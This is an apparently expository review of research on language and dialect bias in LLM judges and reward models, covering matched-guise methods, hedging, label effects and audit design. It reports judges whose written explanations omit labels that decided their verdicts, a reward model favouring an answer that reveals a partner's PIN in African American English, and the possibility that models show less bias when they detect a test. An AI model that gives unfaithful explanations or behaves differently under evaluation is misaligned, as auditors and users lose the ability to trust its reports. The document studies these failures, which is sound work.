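None of the six judges significantly preferred either native or non-native English. All six significantly preferred confident to hedged English, and the confident version won 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hedged one.

Like a paired *d*, these ratios measure how consistent a preference is rather than how large. Claude's ratio is 7.0 and GLM's is 2.9, even though GLM's average gap is nearly twice Claude's. GLM's ratings of an unchanged paper vary more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.85 against Claude's 0.49, so the hedged version more often scores higher by chance.

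How much a gap in ratings affects decisions depends on how close the judge's ratings are to the cut-off. Claude's average rating is close to it, and Claude accepted only the confident version of about one paper in five. Gemma and Qwen gave average ratings of about 7 and 8, so they accepted nearly everything, and a substantial gap in their ratings changed almost no decisions. If a conference raised its cut-off to suit such generous judges, many more decisions would change. Gemini's decisions were unstable even where it had no preference. It accepted only the native-English version of 11.1% of papers and only the non-native-English version of 10.9%.

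The judges' preference for the confident versions seems to come mostly from marking down hedging. All six rated the hedged versions lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions higher than the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points. The researchers also edited the hedges and boosters separately for the three commercial models. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' ratings, while removing the boosters significantly affected only Claude's. Surprisingly, adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered the ratings further, perhaps because a program inserted the words by rule and sentences that are both heavily hedged and emphatic read badly. Some of the penalty for hedging may also be justified if a hedge weakens the claim itself.

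Gemini gave the original papers an average of 5.29, compared with 4.74 for the confident rewrites and 4.52 for the hedged ones. Something about the rewriting lowered even the confident versions' scores by 0.55 points, more than twice the gap between the two guises. If the researchers had compared the originals only with the confident versions, they might have concluded that Gemini penalizes confident writing.

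The judges also scored each paper's soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. Four of them significantly favoured the native versions on clarity, but not in their overall ratings. Confident writing raised all six judges' scores for soundness, significance and evidence, although the confident and hedged versions described the same experiments. When the researchers combined nativeness and confidence in 126 of the papers, every judge favoured confident non-native English over hedged native English more often than the reverse, and four did so significantly.

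Measuring agreement with human reviewers would not have revealed this problem. The researchers measured how closely each commercial model's ratings matched the average human rating of the original papers, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude scored 0.882, higher than the 0.835 for a human reviewer compared with the other reviewers. Yet Claude marked down hedging more consistently than any other judge. Human reviewers may also mark down hedging, but the researchers did not show them the rewritten papers.

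### Did the paper study miss a bias?

As a positive control for the rewrites, Macharla Vasu and colleagues created a preference for native English to test whether their method could detect it. They told the judges to place substantial weight on linguistic style, without mentioning native or non-native writers, and repeated the comparison on 126 papers.

GPT-5.5 now favoured the native versions 6.8 times as often as the non-native ones, Claude 4.3 times, Gemma 2.9 times and Gemini 2.2 times. All four preferences were significant, but Qwen's ratio of 1.7 was not, and GLM still showed no preference. We can therefore conclude little from the lack of a gap for Qwen and GLM in the main comparison. They may not have detected the difference in style, or they may have detected it but not followed the instruction.

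For the other four, the control rules out a strong preference but not a weak one. In the main comparison, GPT-5.5 rated the native version higher for 17% of papers and the non-native version higher for 14%. With so many ties, the true preference could still be about 1.7 to one. Such a preference would barely affect the average rating, which was 3.6 for both versions, but it could change the outcome for a paper near the cut-off.

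### Why the three studies differ

The studies used different scales, so we express each gap as a share of the largest one possible, which is 4 points on a five-point scale and 9 on a ten-point scale. Non-native writing lowered GPT-5.4's ratings of the learners of Japanese by 16% of the scale for status and 24% for fluency. It lowered the student essays' scores by 15% of the scale with Llama and 10% with Qwen. It had almost no effect on the research papers' scores.

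Visible mistakes are probably part of the reason. The emails contained the learners' own errors, and the altered student answers contained phrases that a native speaker would notice at once. The non-native papers had no such mistakes, and most of their sentences were unchanged, so a judge that penalises obvious learner errors could easily pass the papers. But mistakes can't be the whole reason, because the student essays with grammar and spelling errors lost less than half as many points as those with non-native phrasing.

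The tasks also differed in how much evidence they gave the judges besides writing style. Solutions in mathematics and programming have an answer to check, but essays mostly don't, which may be why style mattered more there. Peer review is also subjective, yet non-native phrasing made no significant difference to it, perhaps because a judge can assess a research paper's methods, results and tables apart from its prose. Priest's complaints, which also contained facts to weigh, produced similarly small gaps. An email asking for a recommendation letter offers little evidence of the writer's intelligence except its language.

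The studies also differ in what the judges rated. Orita and colleagues asked about the writer, while the other two studies asked about the work. A judge may consider a writer less educated and still give the work a fair mark, just as the judges of the papers found some versions clearer without rating them higher overall. So we can't infer from the status gap in the emails how often a model would refuse a learner's request. An auditor could find out by asking the same model to rate the writer of each email and then, in a separate session, to decide whether to grant the request.

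These explanations are all uncertain because no model appears in more than one of the three studies. The models that judged the student answers were from 2024, and most of those that judged the papers were much newer, so some of the difference could be due to the models themselves. Running the emails, answers and papers through one set of judges would be an easy way to find out.

### Reward models

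Because a reward model's scores shape a chatbot's training, even a small preference for one dialect can affect all the chatbot's later answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It used rules to convert the prompts and answers from Standard American English to African American English and checked whether the models still gave the better answer the higher score.

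Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the fall was significant for 12 of the 17 models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the exchange was in SAE, but favoured an answer that revealed the PIN when it was in AAE. Such a mistake harms the user differently from a low mark, because it trains the chatbot to give worse answers in one dialect.

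All 17 models also gave the SAE texts higher scores than their AAE counterparts. With pairs written by people, however, including the 2,019 pairs of tweets from Groenwold and colleagues, six models favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two had no significant preference. The rule-based AAE may have scored badly because it was unnatural. AAE speakers had rated the output of one of the two conversion programs only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. But reward models are designed to score answers, and the tweets were not answers. A fair test would need questions and answers that AAE speakers had written in both varieties.

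Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models preferred an SAE answer to an AAE one, even when the user had written in AAE. Training a chatbot with these scores would steer it towards SAE. AAE speakers might not mind this, as Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found an AAE chatbot less trustworthy than an SAE one.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same correct answers to reasoning problems and changed only the dialect of the question. The effects were small (*d* of at most 0.25), and every model's preference changed direction depending on the kind of problem. On average, answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the question was in SAE, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in AAE. Averaging over all the problems would have hidden much of this variation. Overall, a reward model that the research institute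 Ai2 built on the Llama 8B base model favoured SAE, while one it built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAE. Developers therefore can't assume that an audit of one reward model applies to its successor.

Text in a less familiar language can score higher. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave four LLM judges and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The LLM judges rated texts in Hindi and Hebrew 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale than texts in Italian, French or Spanish. The reward models' scores tended to be higher for languages with less web text (a rank correlation of −0.81). The LLM judges also received their instructions in each language, which could explain some of their gap, but the reward models received no instructions and showed the pattern more clearly.

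This is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply gave lower scores to text they found hard to process. Zhou and colleagues found that models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about a text, though this tendency explains only part of the pattern. The contrast with dialects may arise because a model treats Hindi as a language in its own right, but treats AAE or a learner's Japanese as a faulty version of the standard.

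Developers usually test a reward model by how often it picks the better of two answers, which can't reveal a shift in scores that affects both answers equally. On a set of safety questions, one reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same cut-off score for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A filter built on that model would let harmful answers through far more often in Ukrainian.

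### Newer models and spoken answers

Audits of LLM judges go out of date quickly. The most recent text judges in the studies above are GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their makers have all released newer models since. Some delay is hard to avoid when an audit uses real documents. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose only models whose training data ended before 2026, because a newer model might have learned which papers the conference had accepted. An audit that uses unpublished texts can test a model on the day of its release.

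More capable models don't necessarily have smaller gaps. In the Japanese study, the two smallest models had the smallest gaps, and GPT-5.4 came closest to the human readers on status and fluency. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 reproduced the stereotypes most strongly in the Dutch comparison. A model that understands language better may also have learned more about what people associate with it.

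Some LLM judges now take recordings of spoken answers as input, which include the accents that written tests leave out. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of interviews and tests. Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British ones, although they all read the same script. This was a verbal-guise experiment, so other differences between the speakers' voices may also have affected the scores.

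## How the question is put to the judge

An auditor has to decide whether the judge sees one guise at a time or both together, and whether the prompt names the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues tried all four combinations on the same texts, and the size of the gap between the guises depended heavily on which combination they used.

### One tweet at a time or two

The study tested three main models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, on the 2,019 pairs of AAE and SAE tweets from Groenwold and colleagues. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, arranged as six pairs of opposites such as intelligence and stupidity or articulation and incoherence. The prompts asked about the content of the tweet, whereas matched guise probing asks about the person who wrote it.

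When the models rated each tweet alone, they rated the AAE versions worse on nearly every trait, but the effects were mostly small to moderate. Llama's paired *d* was below 0.5 for nine of the twelve traits. On articulation, *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, while on determination it was below 0.2.

When the models rated the tweets side by side, the gaps grew on most traits. DeepSeek-V3 changed most, and its average *d* rose by about 52%. On a five-point scale, it gave the SAE tweets an average of 3.31 for articulation and the AAE tweets 1.83. For determination, the averages were 3.03 and 3.00.

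Part of the rise in *d* may not reflect a stronger preference, because two ratings in the same answer probably share some random variation that would differ between separate answers. But the ratings themselves also changed. AAE tweets received a 3 for stupidity 1,366 more times than SAE tweets when rated alone, and 4,458 more times when rated side by side.

The side-by-side prompt also told the model to list its ratings under "Person 1" and "Person 2", while the single-tweet prompt mentioned no person. Some of the increase could therefore come from prompting the model to judge the writers. For Llama, the two conditions also cover different tweets, because it refused to rate about 40% of the tweets shown alone but only 11% of the pairs, and the researchers excluded the refusals.

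Kondapally and colleagues repeated the test on two other Llama models. The gaps were in the same direction, but side-by-side comparison did not consistently widen them unless the prompt also named the dialects. So an auditor can't assume that a side-by-side test will produce the larger gap.

### Why the classic experiments keep the guises apart

The Montreal psychologists played a speaker's two recordings as far apart as they could. A listener who recognises that both come from the same speaker knows what the experiment is about and can adjust the second rating to match the first. The separation also helps listeners rate each voice on its own rather than against the other. Most teachers and landlords judge without such a comparison too, since they never see the same essay or message in two dialects.

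In a side-by-side test, as in the German decision task, even a slight preference can decide nearly every case. Suppose a judge takes 0.2 points off any letter in AAE, and its repeated scores for the same letter have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If it has to choose between two guises of one letter, it will pick the SAE version 92% of the time. If the letters instead come from different applicants, whose merit varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, an SAE letter will beat a randomly chosen AAE letter only 56% of the time. The penalty is 0.2 points in both cases, but the 92% figure makes it look overwhelming.

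Comparing texts side by side may also make a judge pay more attention to their surface. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on 319 pairs of answers in which the worse one looked good but didn't follow the instructions. GPT-4o-mini identified the better answer 78% of the time when it scored the answers separately and 68% when it compared them side by side. On 1,131 ordinary pairs, it did better with side-by-side comparison (67%) than with separate scores (62%). Developers therefore have a good reason to use side-by-side comparison, even though it strengthens some superficial preferences.

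If a system ranks texts against each other, the audit should do so too. An employer may paste several applications into one prompt and ask for a shortlist, and developers often have an LLM judge choose between two chatbot answers. Real applicants don't submit the same letter, so a more realistic test uses two different applications of similar quality, A and B. It presents A in AAE with B in SAE, then A in SAE with B in AAE. If the judge picks the SAE application both times, the dialect has decided the outcome.

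Each comparison should also run in both orders, because many judges favour an answer for its position. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this as one of the 12 biases in its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. Each judge compared two answers with the better one listed first, then again with the order swapped. The swap reversed 10% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 46% of Qwen3 8B's.

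### Adding a dialect label

In half of their conditions, Kondapally and colleagues told the model which dialect each tweet was in. When the models rated tweets one at a time, the label made little difference overall, though the gaps between dialects were somewhat smaller with it for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. When the models judged tweets side by side, the label widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers write in their discussion that naming the dialect intensified the bias across all models and traits, a broader claim than these results support. The labelled side-by-side prompt always puts the SAE tweet first, so a preference for the first text could account for some of the gap.

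They present the finding as contrary to that of Hofmann and colleagues, whose models associated more favourable traits with Black people named in the prompt than with AAE text that did not name them. But the two experiments differ in several ways, and the German study by Bui and colleagues, which also found more bias with a label, differs from both.

| Test | What the prompt named | Included a writing sample | Showed both groups together | Result compared with unlabelled dialect |
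|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Racial group | No | No | More favourable |
| Kondapally and colleagues, alone | Dialect | Yes | No | Similar or smaller gap |
| Kondapally and colleagues, side by side | Dialect | Yes | Yes | Larger gap in two of three models |
| Bui and colleagues | Dialect | No | Yes | Usually more bias |

This may be partly because developers' training against racial insults doesn't extend to dialects. But both results with clearly more bias come from prompts that showed the two varieties together, so the comparison may matter as much as the label.

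A cleaner experiment would show a model one AAE tweet at a time and tell it either the dialect or the author's race. Human annotators in Sap, Card and colleagues' study were more lenient when given either kind of information, but they also received guidance on AAE.

With language models, though, naming a group doesn't always produce favourable answers. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports that stating a person's gender or background explicitly affected models' decisions more than hinting at it with a name. An auditor should therefore test the information that the real system receives. The prompt should state an applicant's ethnicity if the employer's form records it, but not if the system sees only a cover letter.

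### Labels on answers that stay the same

Other studies keep the wording of the answer the same and add a statement about its author. JudgeBiasBench tests for gender and race bias using pairs of answers to the same question. It adds a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better answer, then counts how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong. Across 18 judges, seven of them reward models, the gender sentences reversed between 9% and 35% of correct verdicts and the race sentences between 13% and 55%.

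These figures don't show how much the judges penalise women or Black people, because the other answer carried no label. "I am a woman" is an odd way to open an answer to an arithmetic question, and a judge might penalise any irrelevant statement, such as "I am sitting down", just as much. The measure also counts only correct verdicts that turn wrong, so it includes verdicts that would have changed without the label and would miss a judge that favoured the labelled author. Giving the two answers opposing labels and then swapping the labels would solve most of these problems.

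*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used that design. Six LLM judges each compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. After the two texts, the prompt gave each one an invented label, such as a date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. The researchers then swapped the labels. If a judge chose the first story in 60 of the 100 pairs when it was labelled 2025 and in 44 when it was labelled 1950, the shift would be 16 percentage points.

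The table shows the shift for three of the judges on the stories. A positive shift means the judge favoured the first label in the row. The figure in brackets is the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Labels | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 / 1950 | 16 (0%) | 71 (0%) | 29 (5%) |
| Educated / uneducated author | 8 (1.5%) | 65 (1.5%) | 74 (13%) |
| Human / LLM | 16 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 25 (0%) |
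| Old / young author | 8 (0%) | 29 (0%) | 20 (0%) |
| Black / white author | 0 (0%) | 4 (0%) | 5 (4%) |

A preference for recent or expert answers can be reasonable for factual questions, since a 1950 account of genetics will be out of date. It is harder to defend for stories, but the average shift was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points).

Race and gender labels had much less effect. The gender shifts ranged from about −6 to +4 points across both sets of texts and all six judges, and the race shifts were also small and mixed. Marioriyad and colleagues call the judges effectively neutral on race, but 100 pairs are too few to establish that. If 20 of the 100 verdicts changed after a swap, the shift would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a real effect of several points could easily go unnoticed. We also can't infer how a judge would treat AAE from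 its small response to a racial label, just as we can't from GPT-4's flattering adjectives for Black people.

### What the judge's explanation leaves out

An explanation can leave out a label that didn't affect the verdict. But GPT-4o's choices shifted by 16 points, so the date must have decided at least 16 of the 100 pairs. Accurate explanations would have mentioned it about that often, yet none did. The date decided most of Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories, and none of its 200 explanations mentioned the date either, so reading them all would have given no hint of the problem.

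Mentioning an attribute in an explanation doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. On the factual questions, 25% of Gemma 3 27B's explanations and 46% of Qwen3's mentioned the author's race, although swapping the race labels shifted their verdicts by only 0 and −3 points, respectively. Both models' explanations often mentioned dates and education on the factual questions but rarely on the stories, so a judge's explanations may seem to disclose its reasons in one task but not in another.

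In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in seven models that wrote out their reasoning before making a hiring, loan or university admissions decision. An LLM suggested features of the applications that might matter and wrote versions with and without each one. The researchers kept features that significantly changed the decisions but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Repeating a fact from the application didn't count as citing it.

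Three of these features concerned language. In the loan task, signs of good English raised approval rates by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points in three models, and a formal tone raised them by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two. In the hiring task, QwQ-32B offered interviews 4 points more often to applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description had no language requirement. All the race and gender effects that passed the same test favoured women and minority applicants. Auditors who varied only names could have concluded that these models tend to favour disadvantaged groups, and missed a penalty for informal or non-native English.

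An LLM wrote the pairs, and some faulty ones probably remained even though another LLM rejected 42% of the proposed features, mostly because the versions differed in other ways. The models also openly cited many of the features that influenced them. Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' backgrounds, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan. Such statements still need testing, because a model can call a factor irrelevant and still be influenced by it.

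Explanations can also be right when the verdict is wrong. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 mistaken side-by-side verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weaknesses of the answer the judge went on to choose. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6.

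Auditors should therefore test paired texts first and read the explanations afterwards, focusing on pairs that received different verdicts. Explanations can still reveal that a judge misunderstood an AAE sentence, or suggest a feature to test next. It helps to read the two explanations for a pair together, because each can seem sensible alone. In one of the loan cases from Arcuschin and colleagues, two applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debt.

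## What a gap does and does not show

A gap shows that raters responded to some difference between two guises, but not which difference it was or whether they were wrong to respond to it.

### Wording that matters to the task

Some differences in wording justify different ratings. A teacher may reward an essay for being clear, and a scientist who writes *may* often means that the evidence is incomplete. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that all six of their LLM judges preferred confidently worded papers, and this preference could be good reviewing rather than bias.

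Some of their sample rewrites support this objection. The original introduction describes a method that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. In the low-confidence version, the method does so "while seeking to preserve" it. Trying to preserve the content is a smaller achievement than preserving it, so a reviewer could fairly give the second version a lower mark. Other hedges don't reduce the reported result. In another passage, the largest effect "appears to occur" for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the sentence still gives the exact percentages.

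The judges' instructions probably didn't cause the penalty, even though they warned against giving vague or unconvincing sections the benefit of the doubt. In a check of shorter prompts on 126 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher 9.0 times as often as the hedged one with the full instructions, and 8.8 times as often without the list of responsibilities and review criteria.

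If Claude were rewarding well-judged caution, it should penalise hedging less in papers with weaker evidence. But it favoured the confident version by 44% to 6% among papers the conference had accepted, and by 37% to 5% among rejected papers. This is only a rough test, since conferences reject papers for many reasons besides weak evidence.

A sharper test would vary the evidence and the wording separately. An auditor could write four versions of a medical abstract, pairing a trial of 50 or 5,000 patients with the conclusion that a drug "clearly reduced" or "may have reduced" deaths. A judge that checks whether the wording suits the evidence should score "may have reduced" higher for the small trial and "clearly reduced" higher for the large one. If a judge instead deducts the same amount for "may have reduced" in both cases, it is responding to the tone.

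Auditors should decide which differences are relevant before they see any ratings. Priest sorted the features of complaints into three families in advance. Delivery, such as grammar and politeness, should not affect the remedy, while content, such as the evidence cited, should. Structure, such as whether the events come in order, was relevant only to procedure. GPT-4o-mini's education gap was 0.032 on the scale from 0 to 2, and delivery accounted for 0.014 of it, structure for 0.010 and content for 0.002. Irrelevant features therefore account for about 44% of the gap if a well-organised complaint deserves a better remedy, and 75% if it doesn't. These figures are statistical associations with features that another model scored, so they don't prove what caused the gap.

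### One dialect, many features

A dialect guise can change grammar, vocabulary, spelling and formality at once, and a rater might object to only one of these. A rater who dislikes *ain't*, which many white speakers also use, could produce a gap that looks like a reaction to AAE.

Accents raise a similar problem with social class. Campbell-Kibler's *Methods for exploring the social consequences of listening* describes a study by Abrams and Hogg (1987), who argued that regional accents often receive low status ratings because listeners assume the speakers are working-class. When they used middle-class Scottish accents, Scottish listeners rated these above the prestigious accent of England on both status and solidarity.

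Campbell-Kibler designed an experiment around a much smaller difference, whether a speaker says *-ing* or *-in'* in words such as *planning*. She interviewed eight white students, four from North Carolina and four from the West Coast, for about an hour each. She then called them back to say the relevant words both ways, copying the speed and intonation of the original.

She cut 32 clips of about 15 seconds from the interviews, four per speaker, and used audio software to make two versions of each that differed only in the endings of two to six words. She spliced new endings into both versions so that any editing flaws would be similar. At least five listeners checked every ending, and she redid those that more than two of them misheard or found strange. In the main survey, each listener heard only one clip from each speaker. Because the rest of the recording is identical, an average difference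 between two versions of a clip can be attributed to the endings.

This precision can make the speech less natural. In the interviews, *-in'* tended to be shorter than *-ing*, and stretching it too far made it sound odd. If the two endings have different lengths in ordinary speech, giving them the same length means comparing a typical pronunciation with an unusual one. Campbell-Kibler tried to match the lengths but avoided versions that sounded emphatic or unnatural.

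In writing, an auditor can change one feature at a time, as Hofmann and colleagues did with short phrases. The tenant's message about late rent could have four versions: one in SAE, one with only habitual *be*, one with only *ain't have no*, and one with both. Suppose their ratings are 4.0, 3.9, 3.5 and 3.0. Habitual *be* alone lowers the rating by 0.1 points and *ain't have no* alone lowers it by 0.5, but together they lower it by 1.0, more than the sum of 0.6. Perhaps readers recognise the dialect only when they see both. The number of versions doubles with each added feature, so testing every combination of five features would take 32 versions.

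Testing one feature at a time helps to explain a gap, but it doesn't replace testing the full guise, because AAE speakers use these features together and face the combined penalty.

### Guises that sound false

Raters may also mark down a poor imitation or a clumsy translation. Soukup's 2012 experiment in Vienna shows how much can depend on one performance. Two women and a man from Upper Austria each recorded a one-minute argument about genetically engineered food, once in standard Austrian German and once in dialect. Then 123 students rated the recordings on 22 five-point scales. The table gives four average ratings, with the standard guise first.

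| Speaker | Natural | Educated | Intelligent | Likeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman K | 3.27 / 4.13 | 4.09 / 3.27 | 4.03 / 3.50 | 3.32 / 3.55 |
| Woman S | 2.37 / 4.26 | 3.42 / 2.95 | 3.35 / 3.30 | 2.49 / 3.61 |
| Man M | 2.87 / 4.43 | 3.78 / 2.90 | 3.77 / 3.21 | 3.45 / 3.69 |

All three of Soukup's speakers seemed more educated when they spoke standard German. K and M also seemed more intelligent in it, and about equally likeable in both guises. S seemed no more intelligent in it and much less likeable. Soukup would have reached quite different conclusions about standard German if she had recorded only S. She suspects that something in S's delivery, such as pitch or tone of voice, caused the difference.

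S's standard guise also received the lowest rating for naturalness, which suggests an awkward performance. But listeners found all three speakers more natural in dialect, and sounding natural may be part of the stereotype of dialect speakers. To separate these explanations, an auditor would have to mix in recordings of people who speak the standard every day. If listeners also rate them as less natural than dialect speakers, the stereotype is probably responsible.

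Most matched-guise experiments on speech use read passages, so their results may not carry over to conversation, even when the reading is fluent. Campbell-Kibler cites an experiment by Giles and colleagues (1980) in which listeners compared feminist and non-feminist women. The feminists seemed more intelligent than the non-feminists in spontaneous speech on unrelated topics, but less intelligent when the women read a passage aloud.

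For written guises, an auditor can measure the effect of translation by translating in both directions. Suppose AAE costs a text *D* points and being a translation costs it *T* points, whichever way the translator worked. The two sets of pairs then give different gaps:

Gap when the originals are in AAE = *D* − *T*

Gap when the originals are in SAE = *D* + *T*

If the gaps are 0.2 and 0.6 points, the dialect penalty is their average, 0.4, and the translation penalty is half their difference, 0.2. An auditor who had translated only from AAE into SAE would have found a dialect penalty of 0.2, half the true value.

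Soukup also criticises the tradition for letting one way of speaking stand for one social group. People change how they speak to suit the situation. Speakers of Arabic and Baluchi in Oman sometimes switch to Baluchi to express contempt, and guests on Austrian television debates shift into dialect to make an opponent look ignorant. A landlord might take AAE in a tenant's message as a sign of informality or annoyance, as well as a clue to the tenant's background. An auditor can ask a separate group of readers how friendly, formal and angry each guise sounds. If the guises differ in tone, the auditor should rewrite them or test the effect of tone within each dialect.

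### Misunderstanding or prejudice

A rater can give a text a low mark without ill will towards the writer, because they misread it or, according to the fluency principle, because it takes effort to read. Even Philadelphia's court reporters often misunderstood AAE, so teachers and annotators probably do too.

An auditor can test for misunderstanding by asking a question about the meaning after each rating. For the tenant's message, the question could be whether the manager changed the shifts once or keeps changing them, which in the AAE version depends on understanding habitual *be*. If the gap is small once the raters who answer wrongly are excluded, that doesn't prove that misunderstanding caused the gap among the excluded raters, because readers who understand AAE have probably spent more time with people who speak it and may like the dialect better.

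Random assignment avoids this problem. The auditor shows a random half of the raters a plain list of the facts beside each message, in either guise, and shows the other half only the message. If the gap is 0.6 points without the list and 0.2 with it, the list reduced the gap by 0.4 points. Most of those 0.4 points probably came from misunderstanding or effort, although the list may also have drawn attention away from the language.

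Raters who can't follow a dialect will struggle to tell good work from bad in it. Campbell-Kibler describes a 1974 study by Arthur and colleagues in which Anglo undergraduates in Southern California distinguished less between speakers in their Chicano English guises than in their standard ones. She calls this a subtle form of discrimination. An auditor can look for it by including strong and weak answers in both guises. Suppose a strong answer scores 8 in SAE and 6 in AAE, while a weak one scores 5 in both. The average gap is 1 point, but only the strong writer loses points.

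Whether a lower mark comes from misunderstanding or dislike makes little difference to the harm done to the person being judged. A student whose teacher misreads an essay still loses the mark, and understanding students' essays is part of the teacher's job. The cause matters more for the remedy, since lessons in AAE grammar could help a teacher who misunderstands it but not one who understands it and dislikes it. Prejudice can also cause misunderstanding, as when students in Rubin's study understood less of a lecture after seeing a photograph of an Asian woman. It is fair to give a text a lower mark for being hard to understand if its intended readers would struggle too, as with safety instructions for the general public.

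### Raters who recognise the test

Raters who work out what an auditor is looking for may hide their preferences. But Soukup, who doubts that researchers need to hide the fact that speakers are repeated, told her listeners in Vienna beforehand that they would hear each person twice. They still rated the two guises of every speaker differently on most scales.

This doesn't show that disguise never matters. Soukup asked how the speakers would come across to a public audience, so listeners could report a stereotype without admitting that they shared it. Teachers who know that their fairness is being tested have more reason to be careful. Soukup also had no comparison group that didn't know about the repetition, so her results can't show whether knowing changed the size of the gaps. An auditor could find out by telling only a random half of the raters. Suspicion will usually shrink a gap, so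 a gap among suspicious raters is still good evidence of a preference, but finding no gap is weak evidence of fairness.

The 2,019 pairs of tweets have been public since 2020, so newer language models may have seen them in training, perhaps along with papers about the biases they revealed. An auditor can write new pairs, keep them private and compare the model's results on the two sets. If a model has a gap of 0.1 points on the public pairs and 0.4 on new pairs of the same kind, the public pairs are a poor guide to how it treats unfamiliar AAE text. The auditor can also give the model an AAE tweet with the first few words of its published translation. If the model completes the translation word for word, it has probably seen the pair, though a failure doesn't prove that it hasn't.

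A model might also detect a test from the prompt, even if the texts are new. For example, the prompt might ask for a rating of a tenant's intelligence from 1 to 5, which few landlords would request. The best precaution is to use the deployed system's own prompt and mix the guises with ordinary messages. Researchers could then run the same pairs under an obviously experimental prompt. A smaller gap under that prompt would suggest that the model shows less bias when it detects a test, although the two prompts would differ in other ways too.

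### From impressions to decisions

People's impressions of a writer can be a poor guide to how they treat that writer. In Bishop (1979), as summarised by Campbell-Kibler, white participants took part in a simulated interview with one of the experimenter's trained assistants. Bishop compared how much the participants said they liked the assistant with how friendly their posture and eye contact were. The two measures agreed when the assistant was white and were unrelated when the assistant was Black and spoke standard English. When the assistant was Black and spoke AAE, participants who gave warmer ratings tended to behave less warmly.

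Some experimenters have therefore measured behaviour directly. Bourhis and Giles (1976) used different guises to ask cinema and theatre audiences to fill in a questionnaire. How people responded to each guise depended partly on the kind of event they were attending.

A gap can also disappear when the situation changes. In an experiment by Cargile (1997), listeners heard recordings in an American or a Chinese accent. They rated both accents equally well when they believed the recordings came from a job interview, but rated the Chinese accent significantly lower when they believed the same recordings came from a lecture. An employer relying on the lecture result would have expected a penalty that didn't appear in the interview setting.

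Ratings also depend on the rater's role. When Street (1985) had student interviewers and interviewees rate each other, the interviewers gave higher competence ratings to interviewees who spoke more slowly and took longer to answer. Observers who later listened to the tapes had the opposite preference. An employer therefore can't use an audit in which annotators read interview transcripts to determine how its interviewers react during a conversation.

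In *The measurement of 'language attitudes'*, Soukup argues that trait scales measure the social meaning a way of speaking has in a particular situation, not a fixed attitude towards a language. Sounding simple may count against a lawyer but help a salesperson charm customers. Results should therefore generalize best when the experiment resembles the situation of interest. For an earlier study of televised debates, Soukup asked listeners to rate anonymous public speakers presenting an argument, because that is roughly what a television audience does.

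An audit of an LLM judge can follow the same principle by using the real documents, instructions and decision. If an auditor also wants to know whether trait ratings are a useful early warning, the judge should rate the writers and make the decisions for the same pairs, in separate sessions. If the pairs with the largest gaps in perceived competence don't also have the largest gaps in decisions, the trait ratings can't be used in place of the decisions.

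### Can an experiment vary race?

Another objection concerns the definition of discrimination behind these experiments. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes audit studies as widely considered a gold standard for detecting discrimination. These studies rest on a causal definition, in which an employer discriminates if changing only the applicant's race would have changed the decision. American courts have used similar language. The computer scientist Judea Pearl cites a case in which the court's main question was whether an employee of another race would have received the same treatment in otherwise identical circumstances (Phenomenal World, 2019).

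Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this definition is wrong. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. Like researchers in an audit study, he changes the signs of race and looks for a difference in treatment. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can change these signs but objects that race is more than its signs.

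Kohler-Hausmann starts from the view that racial categories are products of history rather than biology. Slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created these categories and gave them meanings that affect how people interpret everything else about a person. For example, wearing a hoodie can have fatal consequences for someone because of their race. Kohler-Hausmann therefore argues that it is a mistake to imagine two people who are identical in every relevant way except race, and that an experiment claiming to isolate race treats it as a skin colour, a name or a way of speaking that happens to trigger dislike.

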